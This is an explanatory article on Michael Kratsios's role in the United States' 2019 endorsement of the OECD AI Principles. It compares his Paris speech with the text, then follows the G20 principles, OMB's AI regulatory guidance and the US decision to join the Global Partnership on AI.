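# Michael Kratsios and the US endorsement of the 2019 OECD AI Principles

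## What the OECD AI Principles are and why the United States backed them

The OECD AI Principles are a short, non-binding set of standards for artificial intelligence (AI) that 42 governments, including the United States, adopted in Paris on 22 May 2019. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Their formal title is the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence; the Council is the OECD's governing body. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies that had 36 members at the time. China is not a member. The US signature drew attention because President Donald Trump's first administration had been pulling away from other international agreements, including the Paris climate accord.

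Michael Kratsios, who announced the US endorsement, was then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy and deputy US chief technology officer. He had held both posts since January 2017 (Brice, *Trump announces pick for U.S. chief technology officer*, 2019). He was still only a nominee for chief technology officer, though MIT Technology Review called him the "recently appointed CTO". The White House had announced on 21 March that Trump would name him an associate director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and make him chief technology officer once he took up that post (*President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Nominate Personnel*, 2019). The Senate confirmed him on 1 August, ten weeks after the Paris meeting (Congressional Record, 2019). He has directed OSTP since 2025, when the Senate approved him by 74 votes to 25 (White House, *Michael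 Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director*, 2025).

### What adherence commits a country to

The OECD's two main kinds of formal act are Decisions and Recommendations. Decisions bind every member that does not abstain. Recommendations have no legal force, but in its notes to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD says they have "great moral force" and expects adherents to do their utmost to implement them in full. An adherent is any country, OECD member or not, that has made this political commitment. A member that does not intend to follow a Recommendation usually abstains, though no rule requires it to. The United States could easily have followed this custom and abstained, but it did not.

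The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, monitors how adherents implement the principles. The 2019 text gave it five years to report to the OECD's governing Council. In that report, the OECD (2024) says it invites national contact points twice a year to enter their governments' AI policies in a structured survey, which feeds a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. In December 2023 the OECD also sent government delegates a questionnaire about difficulties with implementation. Governments mostly report on themselves and face no penalty for doing nothing, and the number of initiatives measures activity better than compliance.

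Any pressure to comply comes from comparison with other countries and from imitation, which is why lawyers call such norms soft law. These norms can shape later laws. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were groundwork for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the binding privacy law that took effect in 2018, as the National Observer noted in *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019). A government that cares about future law therefore has some reason to care about the wording of a nonbinding text.

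### The 2019 text

The document runs to about four pages. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Its first half sets out five principles, mainly for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it. (The OECD revised the text in 2024. What follows is the version that the United States endorsed in 2019.)

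1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Stakeholders should pursue beneficial outcomes for people and the planet, such as reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should uphold democratic values, human rights and the rule of law, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, with safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
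3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The last two principles matter most for later arguments about regulation. Under the safety principle, a system should work properly throughout its life, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse why a system produced a given result. They should also systematically and continuously manage risks at every phase of the system's life, including those related to privacy, digital security, safety and bias. Accountability means AI actors are responsible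 for their systems working properly and for respecting the other four principles.

Most of these duties include a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context" or "consistent with the state of art". The text does not define when a risk becomes unreasonable or assign any authority to decide.

The second half contains five recommendations. Governments should invest in AI research and open datasets. They should foster the infrastructure and data-sharing arrangements that AI needs, and shape policy to help trustworthy systems move from research into use. They should prepare workers for change, with training and support for people who lose their jobs. They should also cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and common ways to measure progress.

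The third of these addresses regulation. It recommends that governments consider controlled environments for testing AI systems and "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. The preamble adds that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, personal data and competition, already apply to AI, though some may need reassessment and new approaches may be necessary. Both supporters and opponents of a new AI law could cite these passages.

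That ambiguity was noticeable at the time. Three days before the adoption, Delcker (2019) pointed out in the POLITICO article *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* that the agreement did not address whether AI needs binding rules at all. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told him it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate". She argued that AI touches too many sectors for one set of rules, and that national regulation and human rights law already cover much of it. Her answer suggests that the omission was deliberate. It also shows that Carblanc, who oversaw the drafting, held a position on regulation fairly close to the White House's.

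American business liked the result for the same reason. On the day the principles were adopted, the United States Council for International Business, some of whose members had helped to scope them, stressed that they were "not prescriptive" (USCIB, 2019). Others thought the text too soft to matter much. In Fortune's newsletter, *Data Sheet—Trump’s Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but thought it better for the United States to join than to stay out. Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed in The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, arguing that if even a few powerful countries wrote the principles into national policy, they could influence the multinational companies that lead AI development.

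"Fluffy" is a fair description of the first principle, but a less fair one of the clauses on risk management and on challenging an AI system's decision. Those clauses would be demanding obligations if a legislature copied them into law, though in 2019 it was very uncertain whether any would.

### How the text came about

The OECD had worked on AI since 2016, when it held a forum on the technology. An international conference followed in 2017. In May 2018 the OECD's digital economy committee agreed to form a group of experts to scope possible principles. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. Its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee.

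The experts met four times:

- Paris, September 2018
- Paris, November 2018
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), January 2019
- Dubai, February 2019

The OECD's list of participants shows that the group included people from non-member countries such as Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, though none of these three was among the 42 countries that adopted the text in May. The list includes nobody from China.

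The committee turned the group's advice into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Less than two weeks later Lynne Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI, gave a presentation that included all ten headings almost exactly as ministers later adopted them (Parker (2019), *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*), so at least the structure was settled well before Kratsios flew to Paris. On 22 May the 36 members adopted the Recommendation at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania joined them.

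### Why Washington took part

In April 2019 Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had "abandoned its hands-off approach" the previous September and begun working closely with the OECD on AI guidelines. *A.I. and Privacy Concerns Get White House to Embrace Global Cooperation* (Dissent, 2019), a privacy blog post, excerpts the article. Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice-president, described the change to the newspaper as a move "from indifference to engagement", according to a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

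The expert group also first met in September 2018, with US officials among its members, so the date may mark the start of the OECD's drafting work as much as a new decision in the White House. Carblanc also told Delcker that the Americans were already "very present on everything digital" at the OECD and probably thought it "the right place to do something". Earlier in 2018, the United States had joined the other G7 countries in a ministerial statement on AI. Brill's comment suggests a real change in attitude, but it built on existing US involvement at the OECD.

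Explanations for the US endorsement differ by source. The most enduring is that Washington feared Europe would set the global rules for technology. An OECD official cited anonymously by the National Observer said that Washington wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology, and that the Americans worried about Europeans becoming the world's rule-setters after the GDPR. Delcker similarly wrote that US officials "reportedly" stepped up their cooperation with the OECD because they were alarmed that the European privacy law could become a global standard. Daniel Weitzner of MIT told the New York Times that Europe was "defining the global rules" for the digital economy, but he was describing Europe's ambitions, not American motives.

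No US official gave this motive on the record in any of these reports, so it is plausible but secondhand. It also needs some qualification, because Europe took part in the OECD process. The European Commission had two people in the expert group, and every EU country that belonged to the OECD adopted the principles. If the US wanted to get ahead of Brussels, it tried to do so by agreeing on a looser text with the Europeans.

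US officials gave more positive reasons. Fiona Alexander, who ran the international office of the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), wrote in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019) that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation. She described the organisation as a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda". The Michael Dukakis Institute quotes Kratsios telling the New York Times that the goal was an international environment that supported AI research and kept the technology in line with American civil liberties. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, also cited values, saying that the United States was keen on a path "more in line with the OECD and our values".

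Alexander also tied the endorsement to domestic policy. In February 2019 Trump had signed Executive Order 13859, which created the American AI Initiative, the country's national AI strategy. Parker's presentation summarised it as a programme to fund research, open up federal data and computing power, remove regulatory barriers, lead on technical standards, train workers and protect the American advantage in AI. The initiative also included international engagement to promote an environment "supportive of American AI innovation". Delcker and the National Observer both wrote that Trump had called for regulating AI in this order, which is misleading. The order did provide for guidance to federal agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches, but it mainly aimed to reduce obstacles. Like the OECD's recommendations to governments, it covered research funding, data, skills and an innovation-friendly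 policy environment.

The overlap with the OECD's first two principles is weaker. A Republican administration with a free-market technology policy would probably not have volunteered phrases like "social justice" or "internationally recognised labour rights". Carblanc told reporters in Paris that the Americans had "been making compromises with the other countries and stakeholders" throughout the negotiation. These phrases may be examples, but she did not say what the compromises were.

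### Who did the work on the American side

Three US officials were in the expert group. Adam Murray came from the State Department's office for international communications policy, and Alexander came from NTIA. Jim Kurose was a senior official at the National Science Foundation and also OSTP's assistant director for AI. Parker held that OSTP title by March 2019. Several other members came from American institutions outside the government, including Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and researchers from Harvard and MIT.

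Kurose had the most visible role of the three officials. With Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA, he moderated the subgroup on the "AI system lifecycle", the sequence from design through testing and deployment to operation. That framework went into the expert group's final paper, which the OECD says informed the draft Recommendation. The duty to manage risk at each phase of the lifecycle depends on the framework. This is the closest thing in the record to a specific American contribution to the text, though it does not establish who wrote which words.

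Kratsios is not on the list of participants, and his documented role was at the political level. He led the US delegation to the ministerial meeting, according to his official White House biography, and he had led US delegations to G7 technology meetings in Italy, Canada and France. In his Paris speech, he said of the United States that "we worked closely with our strong international partners" to draft the principles (the text is on LittleSis, a database of people in power).

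He was also well placed to steer the work from Washington. OSTP had no director until January 2019, and Kratsios was its de facto leader for much of the two years before that, as FedScoop reported in *Trump to nominate Michael Kratsios to U.S. CTO role*. The expert group's first two meetings fell in that period, and Kurose attended them with an OSTP title. Pressman and Lashinsky credited the endorsement to Kratsios's influence but did not report how he had used it. The record does not show whether he gave the negotiators instructions, asked for changes to the draft or made the decision to endorse it.

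## What Kratsios said in Paris and how he squared it with opposing regulation

Michael Kratsios spoke at the OECD Forum in Paris on 21 May 2019, the day before ministers adopted the Recommendation. He told the audience that "tomorrow, we will unveil" it. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* lists the remarks under 22 May, and LittleSis, which has a full copy, puts them in May 2020. The wording still looks reliable, because an archived White House page on AI and American values quotes two passages that match the LittleSis copy, and a trade press report, NextTV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*, includes his most contentious line about policy.

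Kratsios spent most of the speech celebrating the agreement, but a little past halfway he turned to the dangers of regulating AI too soon. His reasons why a government so wary of AI rules should sign a set of AI principles are scattered through the speech.

### The case for signing

Kratsios presented the principles as a statement of what democracies already believe. He said that "America and like-minded democracies of the world" were about to adopt shared principles on AI, which they had never done before. A country gives up little by signing a text that describes its own convictions. His list of convictions differed slightly from the OECD's. Both include freedom, privacy, dignity and the rule of law. Kratsios left out equality, non-discrimination, diversity, social justice and labour rights, and he added "free, fair, and reciprocal markets", which the Recommendation does not mention. He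 also counted respect for intellectual property as a democratic principle, whereas the OECD text mentions intellectual property only in the preamble, as one of the areas of law that already bear on AI.

He also pointed to the match with Trump's American AI Initiative, saying "Those policies should sound familiar". If the OECD's recommendations resembled what Washington was already doing, nobody at home could accuse him of importing foreign rules. The two do match on research, data and training, but the Recommendation has no direct counterpart to the initiative's item that OSTP (2019) called "Removing regulatory barriers" in slides that June.

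Kratsios's most important point was that, given the "diversity of statutory frameworks, regulatory approaches, and histories" among OECD members, it was no surprise that their technology policies might differ. If countries can share principles and still regulate differently, then endorsing the principles does not commit the United States to anything like the European Union's privacy law. The text of the Recommendation supports him. It has each government review its own framework, and the common instruments it envisages are technical standards and comparable ways of measuring progress, not a common law.

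Kratsios said the OECD "works best" when it uses its research capabilities and brings together people with different perspectives. He immediately added that more research "before suggesting regulatory action" was foundational to the White House's AI agenda. This sequence strongly implies that he thought the OECD should stay out of rule-making, though he did not say so.

OECD officials envisioned a larger role for the principles and cited a precedent to Delcker. In April 2019 the London Metal Exchange had announced that by the end of 2022 it would trade only goods that complied with the OECD's guidelines on responsible mineral supply chains, even though those guidelines were also voluntary.

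### The case against hurrying

Kratsios wanted policy "not based on fear, but rather on facts and clear evidence", and said that "the only way we can gather that evidence is to allow innovation". He had made a similar argument in May 2018, when he told a White House meeting of technology and business executives that "We didn't regulate flight before the Wright Brothers took off at Kitty Hawk", according to Quartz's *The US plan for AI is to let Google, Facebook, and Amazon do what they want*.

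The comparison with the Wright brothers doesn't work very well for 2019, when AI was already in everyday products. In Paris, Kratsios used the mobile phone instead, saying that when engineers first developed it, nobody knew how much it would one day do besides handle calls. That is a better analogy, but it can also support the case for regulation, since people failed to foresee some of the harms too.

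Kratsios then warned that a "rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations" would "cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments", but he named no country. MIT Technology Review contrasted the principles with the use of face recognition in China to watch ethnic groups associated with dissent.

In that warning, Kratsios objected to regulation that was hasty, burdensome or duplicative, which leaves room for rules that are careful, light and not redundant. He still allowed for some regulation in December 2025, when he said that AI's benefits "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", as Fox News reported.

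The Recommendation gives some support to the worry about duplication, since its preamble notes that existing laws already bear on AI, but less to the worry about competition. The preamble describes trustworthiness as a potential "competitive parameter in the global marketplace", on the reasoning that people will adopt systems they trust. If so, a sensible safety rule might help a country's companies. Kratsios also gave no evidence that regulation had made any country lose its lead, or was about to. This is awkward because he asked regulators for facts and clear evidence in the same speech, and the loss of the lead to authoritarian states was itself a harm that had not yet happened.

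### "Flexible, light touch"

Kratsios said the Recommendation "calls for flexible, light touch policy environments" that support research and encourage innovation and competition. The 2019 text does not call for this, and the words "light touch" appear nowhere in it. "Flexible" appears only in the OECD's background notes, where it describes the standard itself, which has to last in a fast-moving field. The provision he was summarising is headed "Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI", and its nearest phrase is "agile transition", meaning the move of trustworthy systems from research into use. The words "encourage innovation and competition" do come directly from the provision, but Kratsios left out the end of the phrase, "for trustworthy AI".

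Kratsios himself said that US policy relied on a "light-touch" regulatory approach, speaking that November at a technology conference in Lisbon, as the government technology site MeriTalk reported. In Paris he seems to have described the Recommendation in terms of the policy he already favoured. NextTV repeated the phrase "light touch" to explain what the administration's support meant, though it also printed the OECD's own summary of the principles, which included continual risk assessment.

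The words "enabling" and "agile" do give Kratsios's position some support, and a government with very light regulation could follow the provision in good faith. But so could a government that passed a detailed AI law with room for experiments. The Recommendation therefore permits light regulation but does not call for it.

The wording later moved slightly closer to Kratsios's position. The current OECD text, revised in 2024, recommends an "agile policy environment" and approaches that "provide flexibility in achieving governance objectives", though this flexibility concerns how governments reach their objectives. The same revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system safely if it risks causing undue harm.

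His coverage of the rest of the Recommendation was very uneven:

| Subject in the 2019 text | What Kratsios said about it |
| --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Economic growth and quality of life "for all"; nothing on inequality or the natural environment |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Freedom, privacy, dignity, civil liberties and the rule of law |
| Transparency and explainability | Nothing |
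| Robustness, security and safety | The word "safe", in a phrase about the principles as a whole; nothing on risk management or traceability |
| Accountability | Nothing |
| Research and development | Basic research and open datasets |
| Digital ecosystem | Only the American initiative's work on "data and resources" |
| Policy environment | "Flexible, light touch" |
| Skills and the labour market | Lifelong education and training; nothing on support for people who lose their jobs |
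| International co-operation | Collaboration among governments, companies and universities; nothing on technical standards |

Lack of time can't explain what Kratsios left out of his speech at the ceremony, though he did speak of strengthening public trust. Alexander's note for the Commerce Department the next day was much shorter and still named all five principles, including transparency, safety and accountability. She also fairly summarized the policy recommendation as an "innovation-friendly policy environment". The OECD's press release (2019) opened with standards for systems that are "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". Kratsios took from the same text a "strong message" that OECD countries "stand together in unleashing AI innovation".

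### Perceived harms and foreseeable ones

Kratsios's speech and the OECD principles differ most on safety. Kratsios warned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". The safety principle that his government endorsed the next day covers "foreseeable use or misuse" and every phase of a system's life, starting with design. Managing a risk at the design stage requires speculating about harms that haven't happened.

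Strictly speaking, the warning and the principle are compatible, because Kratsios was talking about governments that make rules, while the duty to manage risk falls on the people and companies that build and run AI systems. He also warned only against "too much" speculation, which allows for some. Read charitably, his position is that companies should think hard about what might go wrong, and governments should wait to regulate until there is evidence that something has. That position is coherent, but it doesn't address what should happen when a company neglects its duty. The Recommendation offers only a thin answer, that AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work, and Kratsios did not mention it.

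The strength of Kratsios's warning also depends on whether the harms of 2019 were only "perceived". Delcker wrote that same week that most cutting-edge systems were prone to discriminating against minorities, and he cited media reports that China was building an AI surveillance system aimed at vulnerable groups. The warning is more persuasive about harms that were still hypothetical, but Kratsios did not say which harms he meant.

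The Recommendation partly addresses the problem that evidence requires innovation through controlled test environments, now usually called regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox produces evidence about a system while limiting the damage it can do. Kratsios left this idea out, which is odd because it suits his argument well. Several adherents have since set up sandboxes. The OECD's 2024 implementation report mentions one that Norway's data protection authority opened in 2020 and another that Spain created in 2022 to test the EU's proposed AI Act on real applications.

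### Why almost everyone could welcome the text

The business council USCIB was pleased that the principles were "not prescriptive". Its president, Peter Robinson, thought the safeguards were "perhaps most important" and singled out the commitments to transparency and accountability, both of which Kratsios had skipped. *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project's technology industry blog, described all five principles in some detail and closed by stressing the need for an "innovation-friendly market".

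Privacy advocates read the principles as a human rights document. On the day of the speech, *OECD to Announce International Standard for AI* (2019), from Marc Rotenberg's Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted the list of rights and values that AI actors should respect, including the social justice and labour rights that Kratsios left out. The next day, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) described the principles as setting out "requirements" for fairness, accountability and transparency, although they have no legal force. CSISAC, the council through which civil society groups advise the OECD, published the same notice as *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019). The notice credits those groups with a key role in developing the principles.

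Earlier in the year, Rotenberg had commended the administration for backing the OECD process, but he also wanted democracies to agree on "red lines for certain AI applications". On 31 May, EPIC (2019) announced that it had urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to begin implementing the OECD principles. It also wanted the agency to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed.

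Some readers took the endorsement as a larger change than Kratsios's speech justified. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *The U.S. Announces Endorsement of OECD’s Principles for Responsible AI* (2019) that it demonstrated an "unequivocal commitment to values-based AI". Cussins Newman, writing more carefully in The Hill, saw US support as furthering a shift towards values that had begun with the February strategy. She praised the provisions for continually assessing AI's impacts because risks "can emerge unexpectedly", whereas Kratsios had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty.

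Pressman and Lashinsky found the principles fluffy, comparing them to "motherhood and apple pie", but thought it better to join. They also noted that the White House had recently declined to support the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against online extremism. That pledge was voluntary too, so the lack of legal force cannot fully explain why Washington was comfortable with the OECD's text. It probably helped that Americans had worked on the draft from the start and that half of it was about promoting AI.

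Each group could find what it wanted in a different part of the Recommendation. Kratsios drew mostly on the recommendations to governments, and EPIC mostly on the rights in the second principle. USCIB liked both the duties and that nobody could enforce them. The clause on regulation offended no one, because "review and adapt" could mean either more regulation or less.

A critic could reply that this is a poor sort of agreement, because the governments wrote nothing down on the question that most divided them, whether AI needs binding rules, and each could keep its own position. Events since then largely support the critic. By 2024, the OECD was reporting that some countries had started to write the principles into binding law. The EU was about to adopt its AI Act, which bans some uses and requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale, and Canada and Brazil were discussing bills.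 The United Kingdom and Israel had drawn on the same principles but chosen non-binding ones of their own, leaving regulation to each sector. If all these policies implement the Recommendation, it cannot have settled the choice between them, and Kratsios's reading of it is no better supported than EPIC's.

The governments did agree on what a trustworthy AI system should be like, and their shared vocabulary proved useful even to those who wanted binding law. The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, both used the OECD's updated definition of an AI system in their binding texts. A draft that took a side on binding rules would probably have lost the support of either the Americans or some of the Europeans. Because the principles avoided that question, the American endorsement revealed very little about how Washington would regulate AI. The administration did not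 propose its own guidance on that until January 2020.

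## The G20 principles, US regulatory guidance and the Global Partnership on AI

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the OECD's text went to the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China and Russia. G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. As the talks opened, The Japan Times (2019) reported that AI was on a G20 agenda for the first time, and that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on principles that China and Russia had not signed.

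### How the OECD text became a G20 text

The G20 ministers agreed on AI principles that copied the OECD's wording almost exactly. The annex to their statement contains all five principles and all five recommendations to governments, including the references to social justice and labour rights that Kratsios had left out in Paris. The ministers dropped the OECD's preamble and definitions and did not set up anything like its monitoring of adherents, though they supported sharing good practice through an online repository.

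In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them. James Modrall, a Brussels competition lawyer, nonetheless wrote in Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ministers had endorsed both.

It is not clear who wanted the distinction. One plausible reason for it is that the principles mostly describe what companies and other AI actors should do, whereas the recommendations cover how governments should spend money and review their laws. Kratsios had drawn mostly on the recommendations in Paris, and these got the weaker support.

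The ministers of the G20 (2019) also introduced the principles by stating that they "are attached in Annex and are non-binding". At the Osaka summit on 29 June, the leaders of the G20 (2019) likewise welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles". Unlike the OECD, the G20 did not ask governments to do their utmost to carry out the principles.

Elsewhere, the G20 documents are closer to Kratsios's Paris speech than the OECD text is. The ministers promised to "look to remove barriers to innovation", and the leaders, including those of China and Russia, supported sharing good practice on regulation that is "agile, flexible, and adapted to the digital era". In his Paris speech, Kratsios had read the word "flexible" into the OECD text.

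Kratsios represented the United States in Tsukuba, and his White House biography describes him as head of the US delegation to the digital economy ministerial. *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合 【資料編】*, the record of the event by its host, Ibaraki Prefecture, includes a guest list for the ministers' dinner. The list names Kratsios; Dennis Shea, a deputy US trade representative; Miao Wei, China's industry and information technology minister; and Konstantin Noskov, Russia's minister for digital development. The day before the talks, Kratsios attended a roundtable where technology companies pressed governments on data flows and responsible AI, according to *G20貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合に向けた官民ハイレベルラウンドテーブルの開催* (2019), an account by JEITA, the Japanese industry association that co-hosted it. None of these documents records what he argued for, so they don't support crediting him with the G20 wording.

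### What changed when China and Russia signed on

In Paris, Kratsios had presented the principles as a commitment by "America and like-minded democracies". The G20 version still includes the line that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". According to the OECD, its secretary-general, Angel Gurría, told the leaders in Osaka that they were affirming an AI that "respects ethical and democratic values".

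China and Russia took on almost no new obligations, since neither became an OECD adherent or had to report on its policies. But endorsing the principles no longer distinguished democracies from other governments. A state that uses face recognition to watch ethnic minorities could support the same sentence about human rights as Canada, probably because the sentence is open to very broad interpretation and supporting it requires very little. The benefit was that companies and officials in the largest economies now had a common vocabulary for AI. The G20's leaders reaffirmed the principles as recently as November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, 2025).

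Washington used the G20 this way again in September 2026. Every member, including China and Russia, backed a US-led text that favours existing regulators over new ones and rules for demonstrated harms over rules for hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

### What US agencies had to weigh before regulating

In a 2019 executive order, Trump directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, to advise agencies on AI in coordination with Kratsios's office and others. OMB published a draft in January 2020. Kratsios introduced it in a Bloomberg op-ed on 7 January, in which he said that choosing between embracing AI and following a moral compass was "a false choice" (White House, 2020). In testimony that the Senate Commerce Committee published for his 2025 confirmation, he said he had "drafted non-regulatory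 guidance for emerging technologies", probably referring at least partly to the OMB document.

In the draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Russell Vought (2020), OMB's acting director, set out ten principles for agencies considering rules for private-sector AI. The draft excluded the government's own use of AI, as well as "strong" or "general" AI, which Vought called "more theoretical". The final version, which Vought (2020) issued on 17 November, dropped the second exclusion but kept the focus on "narrow" systems that do specialised tasks.

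Vought did not arrange the guidance as a checklist, but an agency following the final version would have had to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is a federal rule necessary? Agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding that it is. If a uniform national standard is not essential, they should consider doing nothing.
2. What would the rule do to innovation and growth?
3. How does the AI system compare with whatever it replaces? If it lowers a risk, the rules "presumably should permit that application".
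4. Is the remaining risk acceptable? Agencies need not mitigate "every foreseeable risk". They should look for unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits.
5. Would something milder work, such as written guidance, a pilot programme with waivers from existing rules, or voluntary industry standards?

Under these tests, an agency would presumably allow a driving system that crashes less often than human drivers, even if its makers can foresee some of the crashes. The OECD text did not say who decides when a safety risk is unreasonable. Vought said each agency should decide, largely by weighing costs and benefits. This is a legitimate way to fill the gap, but the OECD principles don't require it. It is a specifically American approach, based on a 1993 executive order on regulatory review.

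Many of the OECD's themes reappear in Vought's ten principles, though often in a weaker form:

| OECD theme | Treatment in the final US principles |
| --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth and the environment | Growth throughout; environmental and distributional effects as items in a cost-benefit analysis |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Privacy, civil liberties and discrimination, including whether AI discriminates less than the process it replaces; nothing on labour rights |
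| Transparency | Agencies may require disclosure, after checking whether existing law is enough; no right to challenge an AI system's decision |
| Safety and security | Attention to safety from design to operation; no duty to keep systems traceable |
| Accountability | An open question about legal liability, under benefits and costs |
| Controlled testing | Pilot programmes, waivers and exemptions |

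The larger difference is that the OECD principles call for the organisations that build and operate AI to manage risks and explain outcomes, while Vought asked regulators to justify any requirement before imposing it on those organisations. He credited the ten principles to Trump's executive order and long-standing federal practice, not to the OECD.

Between January and November, Vought made the cases for and against regulation more explicit. He added that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" could help US companies compete, and that rules that reduce accidents can build public trust. This is slightly at odds with Kratsios's warning in Paris about rushed regulation. Vought also wrote that agencies should not impose mandates that harm innovation, and that excessive caution could undermine America's lead.

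The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) described the final guidance as reaffirming the administration's light-touch approach. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called it reasoned and nuanced but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The administration had nine weeks left in office when the guidance was finalized, so whether it had any effect depended largely on the next administration.

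### What Washington asked of Europe

When the draft came out, VentureBeat reported that OSTP said "Europe and our allies should avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models" and consider an approach similar to the American one. OSTP argued that the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was to keep America and its partners at the centre of innovation.

Eight months earlier, in Paris, Kratsios had defended differences between OECD members' technology policies. His argument should have applied to Europe's freedom to regulate heavily as much as to America's freedom to regulate lightly, but his office was now asking Europe to follow the American model. The request did not contradict the Paris speech outright, because one government may urge another to change its laws without claiming that a shared text requires it to. Still, he clearly did not welcome all the differences equally.

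The European Commission published its own plans to regulate AI on 19 February 2020. *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy Compared to US* (Boyd, 2020) found them similar in nature to the January draft but reported that Kratsios thought at least one aspect fell short. According to the advocacy group Digital Liberty, Kratsios warned in a Washington Post op-ed that heavy EU regulation of AI could benefit China. He was more conciliatory in remarks reported by MeriTalk, saying that Americans and Europeans might not "see eye to eye on every aspect of technology policy" but agreed on "the principles that matter most".

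### Refusing and then joining the Global Partnership

France and Canada promoted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an advisory body meant to guide the responsible use of AI. By early 2020, every G7 government except the United States supported it. White House officials feared that it would hurt American technology companies, although its recommendations would not be binding and it could not regulate private firms, as The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) explained.

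That fear is easier to understand given that the EU's privacy law had grown out of voluntary OECD guidelines, though it looks excessive if only legal force matters. In January 2020 France's digital minister, Cédric O, tried to persuade Washington to join by warning that refusing would help China export its approach. He also argued that Western countries needed "some rules that must be common", but common rules were what the White House feared. Kay Mathiesen, who studied computer ethics at Northeastern University, pointed out that staying out offered limited protection, since global companies might still have to follow rules that the other G7 countries developed.

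The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 28 May 2020, when G7 technology ministers met by video. Kratsios, by then chief technology officer, told Fox News that the administration had hesitated because the plan was "overly focused on regulation" and neglected research and commercialisation, but that it was comfortable with the result after "years of negotiation". He told the Associated Press, in an interview that appeared in WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), that the Americans had pushed hard to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

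His other reason was China. He acknowledged that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one an important check on China's approach to AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response.

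Chinese surveillance cannot by itself explain why the US decided to join GPAI, because it was already well known in 2019, when Washington was still refusing, though the pandemic may have made the issue more urgent. The change in GPAI's remit is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is mainly Kratsios's own account, and he did not tell these outlets which provisions the Americans had removed.

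### The conditions he set

Kratsios seems to have required that joint work leave each government free to decide how to regulate. The OECD and G20 texts already did this, but by his account GPAI did so only after the negotiations. A lack of legal force was not enough to satisfy him, or the United States would have joined GPAI at the start. He did not insist that only democracies take part, since he had led the US delegation to a G20 meeting where China and Russia accepted the principles.

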